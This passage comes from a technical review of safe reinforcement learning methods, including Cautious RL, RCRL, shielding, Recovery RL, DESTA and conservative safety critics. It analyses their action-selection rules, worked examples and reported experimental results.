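Both κ and the horizon H depend on how often the agent has visited the state. On the first visit κ is 1, so the agent takes the lowest-risk action whatever its Q-value. With further visits, κ rises until the shortlist contains every action whose estimated risk is below the critical probability, while H falls from the observation radius to 1. A shorter horizon leaves fewer moves in which something can go wrong, so the estimated risk falls and some discarded actions become acceptable. Hasanbeig and colleagues leave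 the exact schedules to the designer. κ and H can each change in steps to reach their final values after a finite number of visits.

The weight on risk, r_p, equals the reward for progress. If the Q-values start at zero, multiplying r_p by ten scales both terms of the formula equally and leaves the choice unchanged. A designer who wants a more cautious agent therefore has to change the critical probability or the schedules, or give the risk a separate weight.

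The published algorithm does not specify what the agent should do if every action's risk is at or above the critical probability. A program needs a rule for that case, such as taking the action with the lowest risk.

### The selection rule in RCRL

RCRL replaces the shortlist with a confidence requirement. The designer sets a maximum risk, Φ_max. For each action, the safety learner calculates a risk Φ by adding a margin for uncertainty to the estimated mean risk, and it permits the action if Φ does not exceed Φ_max. The required confidence C(n) starts below 1 and falls towards zero as the number of visits to the state, n, grows. The margin shrinks with it, until the safety learner compares only the mean with the limit.

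The agent then chooses at random among the permitted actions, with probabilities given by the softmax rule:

Pr(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/T), summed over the permitted actions b.

The temperature T controls how strongly the choice favours high Q-values. At a low temperature the agent nearly always takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value, and at a high temperature it chooses almost evenly among the permitted actions. The formula has no penalty for risk, so two permitted actions with the same Q-value are equally likely even if one is just under the limit and the other is almost harmless.

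If no action meets the limit, the agent enters what Mitta and colleagues call "safety mode". It keeps taking the action with the lowest mean risk until it reaches a state with an acceptable action. RCRL's definition of risk assumes this behaviour.

Safety mode also has a weakness, because it ranks actions by their mean risk and ignores their uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the agent has two actions. One has a mean risk of 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the other has a mean of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.09. At C = 0.9, the reported risks are 0.14 and 0.37, but safety mode takes the second action because its mean is slightly lower. Ranking by Φ would avoid this, but it would make the agent even more likely to repeat actions it already knows.

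### A worked example with four actions

Suppose an agent near a pit can wait, take a detour, walk along a ledge or jump across. The Q-values of these actions are 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90, respectively. We keep them fixed to show the effect of the safety learner alone. Without restrictions, a reward learner would favour the jump.

For Cautious RL, let the critical probability be 0.5 and r_p be 1.

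| Action | Q-value | Risk at first visit (H = 2) | Risk at late visit (H = 1) | Score at late visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Detour | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Ledge | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Jump | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | Not permitted |

On the first visit only waiting and the detour are below 0.5, and with κ = 1 the agent has to wait. If κ rises to 2 while the horizon is still 2, the agent takes the detour, which scores 0.15 against 0.05 for waiting. By the late visit the ledge is below the critical probability and κ is large enough to include it, so the agent walks along the ledge. The jump remains forbidden, and even without the threshold it would score only 0.20 because of the risk penalty.

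For RCRL, let the maximum risk be 0.10 and the temperature 0.2. The risk figures differ from those above because RCRL assumes the safest continuation. The means and standard deviations also stay fixed, and only the required confidence changes.

| Action | Mean risk | Standard deviation | Reported risk at early visit (C = 0.9) | Reported risk at late visit (C = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
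| Detour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Ledge | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Jump | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

At the early visit the agent is allowed to wait or take the detour, and the softmax rule makes it wait with probability 27 per cent and take the detour with probability 73 per cent. At the late visit the margin has shrunk from three standard deviations to half of one, and the ledge comes within the limit. The probabilities are then 84 per cent for walking along the ledge, 11 per cent for the detour and 4 per cent for waiting. If the designer had set the limit at 0.01, no action would have qualified at either visit, and safety mode would have made the agent wait.

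### How an untried action loses its safety margin

In the RCRL example, the ledge became available although the agent had learned nothing about it. C(n) depends on how many times the agent has visited the state, regardless of which actions it tried there. The agent could have spent every visit waiting or taking the detour. Once C falls to about 0.31, the safety learner permits the ledge based only on the prior.

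Mitta and colleagues lower C deliberately, because the agent may have to take actions it is less sure about to find a good policy. However, softmax chooses only among the permitted actions, so repeated visits to a state don't give the agent evidence about the others and are not a good reason to lower C. An agent that waits in one place also adds a visit at every step, so C can fall quickly while the agent learns almost nothing new.

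The jump stays forbidden however low C becomes, because its mean risk alone is above the limit. For the ledge, however, the agent loses the protection that distinguishes RCRL from a method based on means. When C reaches zero, Cantelli's inequality gives a lower bound of zero on the probability that the risk is below the mean, so it provides no guarantee.

One remedy would be to make C depend on how often the agent has tried each action, which the safety learner already counts. An untried action would then keep its full margin, but the ledge's reported risk would stay at 0.24 and the agent would never try it. Keeping C from falling below 0.5 would also rule out the ledge permanently, with a reported risk of 0.12. Without another source of information about the ledge, the agent must either accept the prior's estimate at some point or never go there.

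Cautious RL also uses schedules that depend on the number of visits to the state. It has no uncertainty margin to lose, but it may shortlist an untried action if its prior model is too favourable, as in the grid experiment.

### Barred actions in the Q-learning target

Both algorithms use the ordinary Q-learning update, in which the target is the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. That maximum includes actions that the safety learner would not permit there. In the example, the jump gives the four-action state an unrestricted maximum of 0.90, but the best action permitted at the late visit is worth only 0.70. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, an earlier action that leads to this state receives a target of 0.81 instead of 0.63. The agent would then prefer that action to another route worth 0.70, even though the jump would be forbidden when it arrived.

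Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, used a similar counterexample to prove that filtering after Q-learning can miss the best safe policy. In their example, an agent chooses between two branches. One leads safely to a return of 2. The other splits later into an unsafe path with a return of 3 and a safe path with a return of 1. Ordinary Q-learning gives the second branch a value of 3, so the agent enters it. The filter then blocks the unsafe path, and the agent ends up with 1. Kalweit and colleagues correct the error by taking the maximum over safe actions only:

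After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, the reward learner updates its value estimate by Q(s, a) ← (1 − μ) Q(s, a) + μ [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ], where μ is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is taken only over actions a′ that are safe in s′.

The second branch now has a value of 1, and the agent chooses the first. In a set of larger decision trees, the restricted update needed 25 to 90 per cent fewer samples than unrestricted Q-learning. The saving was largest in the trees with the most unsafe branches to ignore.

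The counterexample applies only partly to Cautious RL and RCRL, which apply the filter throughout training. When all Q-values start at zero and rewards are never negative, an action that the safety learner never permits cannot raise the maximum. The error appears when Q-values start high, or when the safety learner permits an action and later forbids it. In the second case, the action's Q-value stays as it was when the agent last took the action, and it continues to affect the values of earlier states.

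If Cautious RL took the maximum over its shortlist of permitted actions while that list was still growing, early Q-values would describe an agent that is allowed only one action in each state. Later updates would correct these values only in states that the agent visits again. It would be better to take the maximum over every action below the critical probability and ignore κ in the update.

Industrial robots and power grids often have built-in controllers that refuse invalid commands, and an ordinary agent learns nothing from the refusal. In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) added a term to the training objective of a deep Q-learning agent so that it could learn from these refusals. In their experiments, the agent hit the constraints less often and came close to the best policy sooner.

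### Removing the filter after training

A policy trained with a safety filter may be unsafe without it. In RCRL's safety mode, the agent chooses actions by risk and ignores the Q-values, so the Q-table does not contain this cautious behaviour. In a state where all the Q-values are still zero, an agent without the safety learner has no reason to avoid the most dangerous action.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this with agents that tried to cut off an enemy snake in a computer game. Some agents trained with a shield and one trained without. Even with a penalty of 100 points for each blocked action, the shielded agents did not learn to avoid violations as well as the unshielded agent. After 270,000 training episodes, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. All the agents performed similarly with a shield, but the agent that had trained unshielded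 did best without one. One possible reason is that the shielded agents were penalised for actions that could lead to a violation later, which is a less direct signal than an actual collision. The unshielded agent learned from real collisions, which are acceptable in a game but which a safety learner is meant to prevent.

If occasional violations are tolerable, the designer can withdraw the shield gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying it with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent sometimes experiences the bad results of forbidden actions. If even one violation is unacceptable, the simplest answer is to keep the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) acknowledges that an agent may come to depend on the filter, but treats this as harmless as long as the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence*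 (2026) uses the same filter in both training and deployment for robots. The policy learns from being overridden during training to choose actions that avoid unnecessary interventions.

The finished policy combines the two learners. For Cautious RL and RCRL, keeping the filter requires the learned transition model, the sensors and the risk calculation as well as the Q-table.

### Whether a forbidden action can be the best one

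Q-learning's convergence theorem no longer guarantees the best policy when some actions stay forbidden. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that these omissions do not matter, because as κ rises and H falls, the safety learner eventually blocks only critically unsafe actions, which an optimal policy would not take anyway.

This holds only if the critical probability and the risk estimates separate bad actions from good ones. Cautious RL can assign a high risk to an action that the optimal policy would use safely, such as the step to the edge of a pit in the earlier example. A critical probability of 0.82, as in the grid experiment, would rule out that step even at the shortest horizon. If the only route to the target runs along the edge, the safety learner blocks the optimal policy.

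Discounting can also make a dangerous action optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of ten steps reduces the value of a reward to about 35 per cent. An agent would therefore prefer a route that is ten steps shorter to a completely safe one, even if the shorter route failed 60 per cent of the time. This policy maximises discounted reward but not the probability of completing the task. Hasanbeig and colleagues accept that the critical probability can affect the final policy when safe and optimal behaviour conflict.

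Mitta and colleagues reply instead that the policy with the highest reward may not be safe, and that RCRL puts safety before expected return. The safety learner is supposed to block a rewarding action if its estimated risk is too high. This defence is more convincing because it does not assume that the two aims coincide, but it means that RCRL should be compared with the best policy that uses only permitted actions.

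RCRL may still fall short of that policy, because the permitted set depends partly on luck. Suppose an action has a true risk of 1 per cent and the agent starts with the weak prior from the earlier examples, which gives a mean risk of 1/16, or about 6 per cent. If the first attempt ends in the unsafe cell, the mean rises to 2/17, or about 12 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, the safety learner will not permit the action again while another action qualifies. The agent therefore stops collecting the evidence that could correct its overestimate, whereas it would keep collecting evidence about an action whose risk it underestimated. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that shielding in general has the same problem, since an inaccurate shield can discard actions that are both safe and optimal.

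Cautious RL's rule always takes the permitted action with the highest score, so without added randomness it may never try one whose Q-value starts low. Softmax gives every permitted action some chance of being chosen. In the worked example, the RCRL agent still waits on 4 per cent of late visits.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a good enough filter need not reduce the final reward. The proof starts with the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever with certainty. A "perfect" filter leaves an action unchanged if it is certain to keep the agent in that set, and otherwise replaces it with one that is. The reward learner treats the filter as part of the environment. When it proposes a forbidden action, it observes the result of the replacement and updates the Q-value of the action it proposed.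 Forbidden actions therefore no longer keep outdated values, and the ordinary maximum over all actions is correct.

The filter makes every policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged, so the best return achievable with the filter equals the best return of any safe policy. A standard algorithm that converges in an ordinary decision process also converges in the filtered one, provided the same filter stays in place afterwards. Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car, using two tasks and five random seeds. One of their filters simulated whether the car could still come to a safe stop after each proposed action. It prevented every violation during training, and the final rewards matched or exceeded those of an unfiltered learner. A neural network that approximated the perfect filter allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered learner committed.

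The theorem requires a filter that exists before training, stays fixed and permits every safe action. The safety learners in Cautious RL and RCRL change during training, and they also forbid safe actions for which they have too little data. Oh and colleagues obtained their filters from a simulator before training the reward learner, so learning what is dangerous happens at an earlier stage. Their standard of safety is also stricter because it allows no chance of failure. In the slippery grid world, the agent could slip into an unsafe cell while crossing the bridge to the target, so a perfect filter would never let it cross and the best safe policy would earn no reward.

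## What sets the balance between safety and reward in experiments

In 2020 Hasanbeig and colleagues tested Cautious RL on a slippery grid and a version of Pacman, both with and without the safety learner. Mitta and colleagues later ran RCRL on similar tasks and varied the prior, the maximum risk and the number of actions. In every test, agents with a safety learner failed less often than agents without one. The size of the reduction depended on settings the designers chose in advance, and one stricter setting led to more failures.

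### Cautious RL on the grid and in Pacman

The robot starts in the bottom left corner of a 20 × 20 grid and has to cross a bridge with red, unsafe cells around it to reach the target. Over 500 training episodes, the unprotected agent ended 36.48 per cent of its episodes in a red cell and reached the target in the rest. With the safety learner on, the agent never entered a red cell and reached the target every time. Training also converged after 170 episodes instead of 500. Since 36.48 per cent of 500 is 182.4, the figure looks like an average over several runs, but the paper does not give the number of runs.

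Hasanbeig and colleagues say they chose the critical probability of 0.82 with the grid's 85 per cent chance of a successful move in mind. An action aimed straight at a red cell has at least a 0.85 probability of entering it, so 0.82 is just low enough to block that action once the agent's model is accurate. They also matched the observation radius of two cells to the gap at the bridge, and both choices required knowledge of the grid.

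The layout must have helped too. If slips are spread evenly over the five nearest cells, an agent taking a step beside a red cell has a 3 per cent chance of slipping into it. One such step per episode would produce about 15 falls in 500 episodes. The agent had none, so there must have been a way across that hardly ever took it next to a red cell.

The Pacman game has four ghosts and more than 80,000 states, and Pacman starts where the ghosts are likely to catch him. Each ghost chases him 90 per cent of the time and otherwise moves at random. Over 20,000 episodes, the safety learner cut the failure rate from 52.69 to 10.77 per cent. The agent with the safety learner took longer routes to win, and the ghosts still caught it more than 2,000 times.

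The paper also claims that the unprotected agent needed 80,000 episodes to win for the first time, but its table gives the same agent a success rate of 47.31 per cent over 20,000 episodes, or about 9,500 wins. These figures can't describe the same run, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### RCRL on the bridge

Mitta and colleagues used a bridge on a grid of the same size but with a less slippery floor. Each move succeeds with probability 96 per cent and otherwise takes the agent in another random direction. The agent sees two steps ahead and calculates risk over two steps. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and an episode ends at the goal, in an unsafe cell or after 400 steps. The agent has five actions in one version and nine in the other, which adds diagonal moves.

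The table gives averages over ten agents per setting. The episodes missing from the totals are those that ran out of time.

| Prior | Maximum risk | Episodes | Failures, 5 actions | Crossings, 5 actions | Failures, 9 actions | Crossings, 9 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 | 173.4 | 299.1 |
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 | 523.2 | 348.9 |
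| Weak | 33% | 500 | 32.1 | 424.3 | 38.9 | 444.7 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 | 14.5 | 17.6 |
| Strong | 1% | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 | 15.4 | 391.7 |
| Strong | 0.33% | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 | 2.2 | 430.0 |
| None (Q-learning) | None | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 | 1,119.2 | 367.9 |

The runs of 1,500 episodes were three times as long, which left more time for failures, so rates are easier to compare than totals. With five actions, Q-learning failed in 66 per cent of its episodes. With a 1 per cent limit, RCRL failed in 28 per cent of episodes using the uninformative prior and 0.1 per cent using the weak prior.

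### The prior

With five actions, the strong prior's mean probabilities equal the true ones, including a 1 per cent chance of slipping into any particular neighbouring cell. The weak prior overstates that chance, putting it at 6.25 per cent. Yet at the same limit of 1 per cent, agents with the strong prior failed 14.4 times on average, while agents with the weak prior failed 0.5 times.

The agents behave differently because their priors give different risk estimates for a step to a cell beside the danger. Under the strong prior, the step succeeds with probability 0.96, and the safest next move then slips into the unsafe cell with probability 0.01. The mean risk is about 0.96 × 0.01, or 0.96 per cent, just within the limit. Under the weak prior, the same calculation gives 0.75 × 0.0625, or 4.7 per cent, so the safety learner blocks the step. The records of visited cells fit this explanation.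 Agents with the strong prior regularly passed through cell (13, 8), next to the unsafe cell (12, 8), while agents with the weak prior went one column further before turning up towards row 13.

The weak prior was safer because its error happened to be on the cautious side. The loss in performance was small in this version. The agents crossed the bridge 385 times instead of 407 and needed about 300 episodes, rather than about 200, to approach the best policy.

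With nine actions, agents with the weak prior and a 1 per cent limit crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes and ran out of time in about 468. Mitta and colleagues suggest that the limit was too low, and some arithmetic supports this. If every unintended cell keeps a weight of 1, each has a mean probability of 1/20. A cell along a straight edge has three unsafe neighbours once diagonal moves are possible, so the agent starts with a mean risk of 15 per cent for any action that leads away from the edge. It would need 280 safe moves with that action to bring the mean down to 1 per cent, compared with 84 for a single unsafe neighbour in the five-action version. Failures also rose, from 0.5 to 14.5, probably because an agent that wanders for 400 steps has many more chances to slip than one that crosses quickly.

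### The risk limit

Raising the limit can increase both reward and failures, as a designer would expect. With the weak prior and five actions, raising it from 1 to 33 per cent brought 40 more crossings and 32 more failures. With nine actions, the same change multiplied crossings by 25 and failures by less than three, so the strict limit had eliminated almost all the reward while preventing comparatively few failures.

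With the strong prior, there was no trade-off between safety and reward. When Mitta and colleagues lowered the limit from 1 to 0.33 per cent, failures fell from 14.4 to 1.1 and crossings rose from 407 to 421. The agents also approached the best policy within about 150 episodes, faster than under any other setting. A mean risk of 0.96 per cent was now over the limit, so the safety learner initially kept the agents away from cells beside the danger. The detour was only a small disadvantage, and fewer episodes ended early.

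With the uninformative prior, the five-action agents failed more often under the stricter limit, in 28 per cent of episodes at a limit of 1 per cent compared with 11 per cent at a limit of 33 per cent. This prior gives every possible next cell a probability of 20 per cent, whichever action the agent takes. No action near an unsafe cell therefore meets a 1 per cent limit, so the agent goes into safety mode and keeps repeating the first action it happens to survive.

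In one run, the agent kept choosing "stay" in cell (13, 1), which it visited far more often than any other. It left only when it slipped, which takes 25 steps on average at a 4 per cent slip rate. If one of the four neighbouring cells is unsafe, a quarter of those slips end in failure. One failure does little to change the agent's choice. After 100 stays and one failure, the mean risk of staying is 2/105, or about 1.9 per cent, while the untried actions remain at 20 per cent. Agents with this setting crossed fewer than 30 times in the first 500 episodes. When Mitta and colleagues extended the runs to 1,500 episodes, more than half the agents still did not get close to the best policy.

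Something similar may explain the poor result for the uninformative prior with nine actions and a 33 per cent limit. An agent beside a straight edge has three unsafe neighbours out of nine possible cells, so its starting risk is 33.3 per cent, slightly above the limit. It would then go into safety mode, as it does under the strict limit. The failure rate was about 35 per cent under both limits.

The effect of a 1 per cent limit therefore depends on the prior the designer chooses. The limit has to be higher than the initial risk estimate for at least one action that leads somewhere useful, or the agent will stop gathering the evidence it needs. The limit has a simpler effect when the safety learner can calculate risk from a complete model of the environment. In the experiments of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used limits of 1 and 0.1 per cent, the limit set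 the minimum distance the agent kept from lava.

Even with a sensible limit, the safest route may not be the one with the most reward. Hasanbeig and colleagues illustrate this with a second grid that has two routes to the target. They compare the values the agent learned with and without the safety learner, but give no failure rates for this grid.

### From one decision to a whole episode

The maximum risk in RCRL applies to each decision. The shortest crossing takes 22 steps. If each step carried an independent risk of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure would be

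1 − 0.99²² ≈ 0.20.

A limit of 0.33 per cent per step would still allow a 7 per cent chance of failure per crossing, and an agent that took a 1 per cent risk on all 400 steps would fail in 98 per cent of episodes. In the experiment, agents with the strong prior and a 1 per cent limit failed in only 2.9 per cent of episodes. The layout of the grid contributed more to this low rate than the limit did, because most of the agents' steps were nowhere near an unsafe cell.

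The gap remains even if the agent knows every probability exactly. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a shield allows two actions in a row because each looks acceptable by itself. An agent that takes both exceeds the overall limit of 10 per cent.

One solution is to divide the episode's risk limit among its steps. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the step limits add up to no more than ε, the episode is unsafe with probability at most ε, provided a known fallback policy meets the limit from every starting state. The proof adds the probabilities, so the steps need not be independent. If a total risk of 1 per cent is divided equally among 22 steps, each step can have a risk of at most 0.045 per cent. If the episode might last 400 steps, that share falls to 0.0025 per cent.

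Risk also accumulates over the many episodes of training. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) bounds the risk for the whole of training by multiplying the limit per episode by the number of episodes. For 500 episodes at 1 per cent, the product is 5, which is meaningless as a probability but does show that the expected number of failed episodes is at most five. To keep the chance of any failure in 500 episodes to 5 per cent, a designer would have to allow only 0.01 per cent per episode, or about 0.00045 per cent per step. Starting from the uninformative prior, an agent would need about 220,000 safe repetitions of one action in one cell before its mean estimate for a single unsafe neighbour fell to that per-step limit.

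### The risk horizon

Mitta and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon, the number of steps over which an agent calculates risk, in a smaller Pacman game with one ghost and about 4,000 states. They compared two agents that both had the uninformative prior, a limit of 33 per cent and an observation radius of three steps. The agent with a two-step horizon failed 77 times in 311 episodes, and the one with a three-step horizon failed 68 times in 275.

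These are failure rates of 24.8 and 24.7 per cent, and they nearly agree because of the stopping rule, not the horizon. A run stopped as soon as its overall success rate exceeded 75 per cent, and every episode in these two runs ended in a win or a capture, so any agent that reached the target would have a final failure rate just under 25 per cent. The only informative difference is that the agent with the longer horizon reached the target 36 episodes sooner, which could easily be luck with only one agent per setting.

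The longer horizon might help because the agent moves away from the ghost before it is trapped. However, Mitta and colleagues point out that a longer horizon also raises risk estimates overall, so the safety learner blocks more actions, as it would with a lower limit. To separate the two explanations, one would have to lower the limit for the agent with the shorter horizon until both safety learners blocked about the same share of actions.

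### The confidence schedule and the observation radius

Neither paper varies the schedule by which the safety learner relaxes, and Mitta and colleagues do not state which function C(n) they used. This choice can greatly affect how soon a risky action is permitted. Suppose an action has a mean risk of 1 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, and the limit is 2 per cent. The safety learner permits the action once the required confidence has fallen to 0.5. If the required confidence after n visits to the state is 0.9 / (1 + n/10), that happens on the 8th visit, but if it is 0.9 / (1 + n/100), it happens on the 80th.

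The schedule also helps to explain the 14.4 failures with the strong prior. The mean risk of stepping beside an unsafe cell was 0.96 per cent, just under the 1 per cent limit, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 per cent. Unless the agent had already gathered evidence about that cell, the step qualified only once the required confidence had fallen below 0.2 per cent, which left almost no safety margin.

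Both bridge experiments used an observation radius of two, which also capped the horizon, and neither paper tests other values on the same task. Hasanbeig and colleagues recommend a conservative radius in an unknown environment, which presumably means a larger one. A larger radius requires more computation for each risk calculation. On a grid with four directions of movement, an agent sees at most 13 cells at a radius of two and 61 at a radius of five. Adding actions also increases computation, and Mitta and colleagues report longer training times with nine actions than with five.

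### Q-learning as the only comparison

Both papers compare their method only with Q-learning. This shows that a safety learner reduces failures in these environments, but not that either design is better than another safe learning method. Mitta and colleagues expect similar improvements over other algorithms but did not test any. They also do not report the size of the penalty their Q-learning agent received for failure, and a larger penalty might have taught it to avoid unsafe cells sooner.

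The experiments do not show which part of RCRL prevents failures. Testing a version that used only the mean risk would show how many failures the uncertainty margin prevents. Cautious RL can't serve as that comparison, because its grid had a 15 per cent slip rate and a different kind of threshold. The bridge table also gives averages without any measure of spread. Averages of 0.5 and 1.1 failures over ten agents mean totals of 5 and 11, so the best two settings with five actions may be equally safe. The gap between 5 failures and the 144 under the strong prior with a 1 per cent limit is much harder to attribute to chance.

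### When protection speeds up learning

On the bridge, the safety learner usually sped up learning, even though it restricts exploration. Q-learning took between 300 and 1,500 episodes to approach the best policy, and about half its agents never did. Mitta and colleagues report four RCRL settings with five actions in which all ten agents succeeded within 150 to 300 episodes. Even the uninformative prior was fast enough when the limit was 33 per cent. In the smaller Pacman game, Q-learning lost all 1,500 episodes.

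The safety learner increases reward by making episodes longer. The agent earns nothing until it reaches the goal, and a fall sends it back to the start. Suppose an exploring agent needs 100 steps to find the goal by chance and has a 3 per cent risk of falling at each step. It survives that long in about 5 per cent of episodes. If a safety learner reduces the risk to 0.3 per cent, the agent survives in 74 per cent. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) gives the same explanation for why shields help when rewards are rare and agents cannot observe the full state of their environment.

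Protection speeds up learning only if failure cuts exploration short and the safety learner still lets the agent reach the goal. With the uninformative prior and a 1 per cent limit, RCRL seemed to learn even more slowly than Q-learning.

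## Other divisions of work between a reward learner and a safety learner

In Cautious RL and RCRL, the safety learner restricts which actions are allowed, and the reward learner normally chooses among them. Other designs give the safety learner its own policy, which can take over from the reward learner's. These designs differ in when the safety policy takes over and in what data each learner receives afterwards. One of these agents hardly ever completed its task unless its learners received the right data.

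### Handing over when the estimated risk is too high

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a pair of policies for robots. The task policy pursues reward and ignores danger, while the recovery policy tries only to reduce risk. A neural network called a safety critic estimates how dangerous an action is:

Q_risk(s, a) = v(s) + [1 − v(s)] · γ_risk · E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ],

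where v(s) is 1 if s is an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and γ_risk is a separate discount factor for danger. At each step the task policy proposes an action. The agent executes it if its estimated risk is within a set limit, and otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action.

The next action a′ in the formula comes from the two policies combined, including any takeover. The critic therefore estimates the risk of what the agent will actually do, whereas Cautious RL assumes the most dangerous continuation and RCRL assumes the safest. But the critic's estimate goes out of date whenever either policy changes, so it has to keep learning.

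The discount factor γ_risk makes more distant violations count for less. A violation that is certain to happen in k steps has an estimated risk of γ_risk to the power k. If γ_risk is 0.8 and the limit is 0.3, a collision that is certain to happen in six steps has an estimated risk of 0.26, and the task policy stays in control. One step later the estimate is 0.33 and the recovery policy takes over. A higher γ_risk gives an earlier warning, but when Thananjeyan and colleagues set it too high, high risk estimates spread so widely that they hardly distinguished safe states from unsafe ones.

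A critic cannot predict violations without examples of them, so the researchers first give the agent recorded violations that they produced on purpose, for example by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. For a simulated task of pulling a block out from among others without toppling any, they supplied 20,000 recorded transitions, although 1,000 were enough. Performance was much worse without this preparation, but it fell far less when the researchers stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy during training. So most of the safety learner's useful knowledge came from violations committed beforehand under supervision, which are not counted in the results.

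In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best of five earlier safe learning methods. On a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it scored three times as high, over three runs. The score is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores the same as one with 9 successes and no violations, so a high score can hide violations. But when violations were counted separately, Recovery RL was among the safest methods in every simulated task.

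The method has no formal guarantee. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had predicted the danger but the recovery policy could not avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic's predictions could also be used to call a human supervisor where a good recovery policy is hard to learn.

### Charging the safety learner for each intervention

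A risk limit takes no account of whether a takeover would help. Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, charge the safety learner a fixed cost for every intervention and let it learn when the cost is worth paying. The two learners play a game in which each has its own objective. If aₜ is the action that the agent finally executes, the reward learner maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

and the safety learner maximises

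E[ Σ γᵗ ( −L(sₜ, aₜ) − c · Iₜ ) ],

where L is the safety cost of the step, Iₜ is 1 if the safety learner acts and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of intervening.

At every step, the reward learner proposes an action and the safety learner proposes an alternative. A third policy, also trained on the safety learner's objective, decides which of the two the agent executes. The safety learner's own policy is deterministic, so the agent does not explore at random when it executes the safety learner's action.

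Without the cost c, the safety learner would have no incentive to return control, because its objective does not include the reward. It could stay in charge and keep the agent somewhere harmless. With a very high c, it would never intervene. At intermediate values, it takes over when the expected reduction in safety costs exceeds the cost of intervening.

This rule can be looser or stricter than a risk limit. Suppose a violation carries a penalty of 1, c is 0.1, and only the next step matters. If the reward learner proposes an action with a 30 per cent risk and the safest alternative has a 25 per cent risk, intervening would reduce the expected penalty by only 0.05. This is less than c, so DESTA allows the proposal, although a 20 per cent limit would block it. If the risks are instead 15 and 1 per cent, DESTA intervenes, although a 20 per cent limit would allow the proposal. A four-step escape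 also incurs a total intervention penalty of about 0.4, so the safety learner starts one only if it reduces the expected violation penalty by more than that. DESTA avoids pointless interventions, but the designer cannot tell from c how much risk the agent will take.

Mguni and colleagues prove that a form of Q-learning finds the safety learner's best response to a fixed reward-learning policy. They also prove convergence when a weighted sum of fixed features represents the values. In theory, the agent can decide when to intervene by comparing the values of intervening and not intervening. Training was unstable when they tried to learn those values and the intervention rule together, so the practical version learns the decision as a separate policy. The theorems do not cover the neural networks used in that version, and they do not bound the number of violations during training.

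The 2023 experiments compared DESTA with six other learning methods. In one, an agent had to choose between a short route through an unsafe zone and longer safe ones. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 100, each step subtracted 5, and each unsafe location had a 50 per cent chance of incurring a safety cost of 100. DESTA found the best safe route, with a total reward of 70, before any other method, and the others went through the unsafe zone. In a simulated moon landing, where leaving a central corridor counted as a violation, DESTA had the lowest safety cost throughout training. It could also make an existing unsafe policy safe by learning when to override it. Mguni and colleagues averaged the results over five runs in small environments and present them as curves rather than counts of violations.

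### Overestimating the danger on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, assumed less prior knowledge than Recovery RL does. Their agent needs no recorded violations and receives only a signal when it has failed. It must therefore fail a few times before it can learn what to avoid. To keep the number of failures low, they train the safety critic to overestimate the probability of failure. The training minimises

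α · [ mean of Q_C over recorded actions − mean of Q_C over the current policy's actions ] + ½ · mean squared error,

where Q_C(s, a) is the estimated probability of failure and α sets the strength of the overestimate. The squared error pulls the estimates towards the observed outcomes. The term in brackets raises them for actions the policy now favours and lowers them for actions in the record. An action looks most dangerous if the policy has begun to favour it but the agent has rarely tried it. If the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as the record, the two means cancel and the extra caution disappears.

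No second policy takes over here. The agent rejects a proposed action if its estimate exceeds a threshold, and draws another from the same policy. The threshold is

(1 − γ) · (χ − F),

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and F is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and F = 0.01, an action qualifies only if its estimated probability of failure is at most 0.0002. If F was above 0.03, the threshold is negative and no action should qualify. In practice the agent draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate among those that qualify, or the lowest overall if none does. Both cases lead to the same action, so on this description the threshold makes no difference to the choice. The limit χ still matters, because the reward learner also pays a penalty for estimated danger, which depends on χ.

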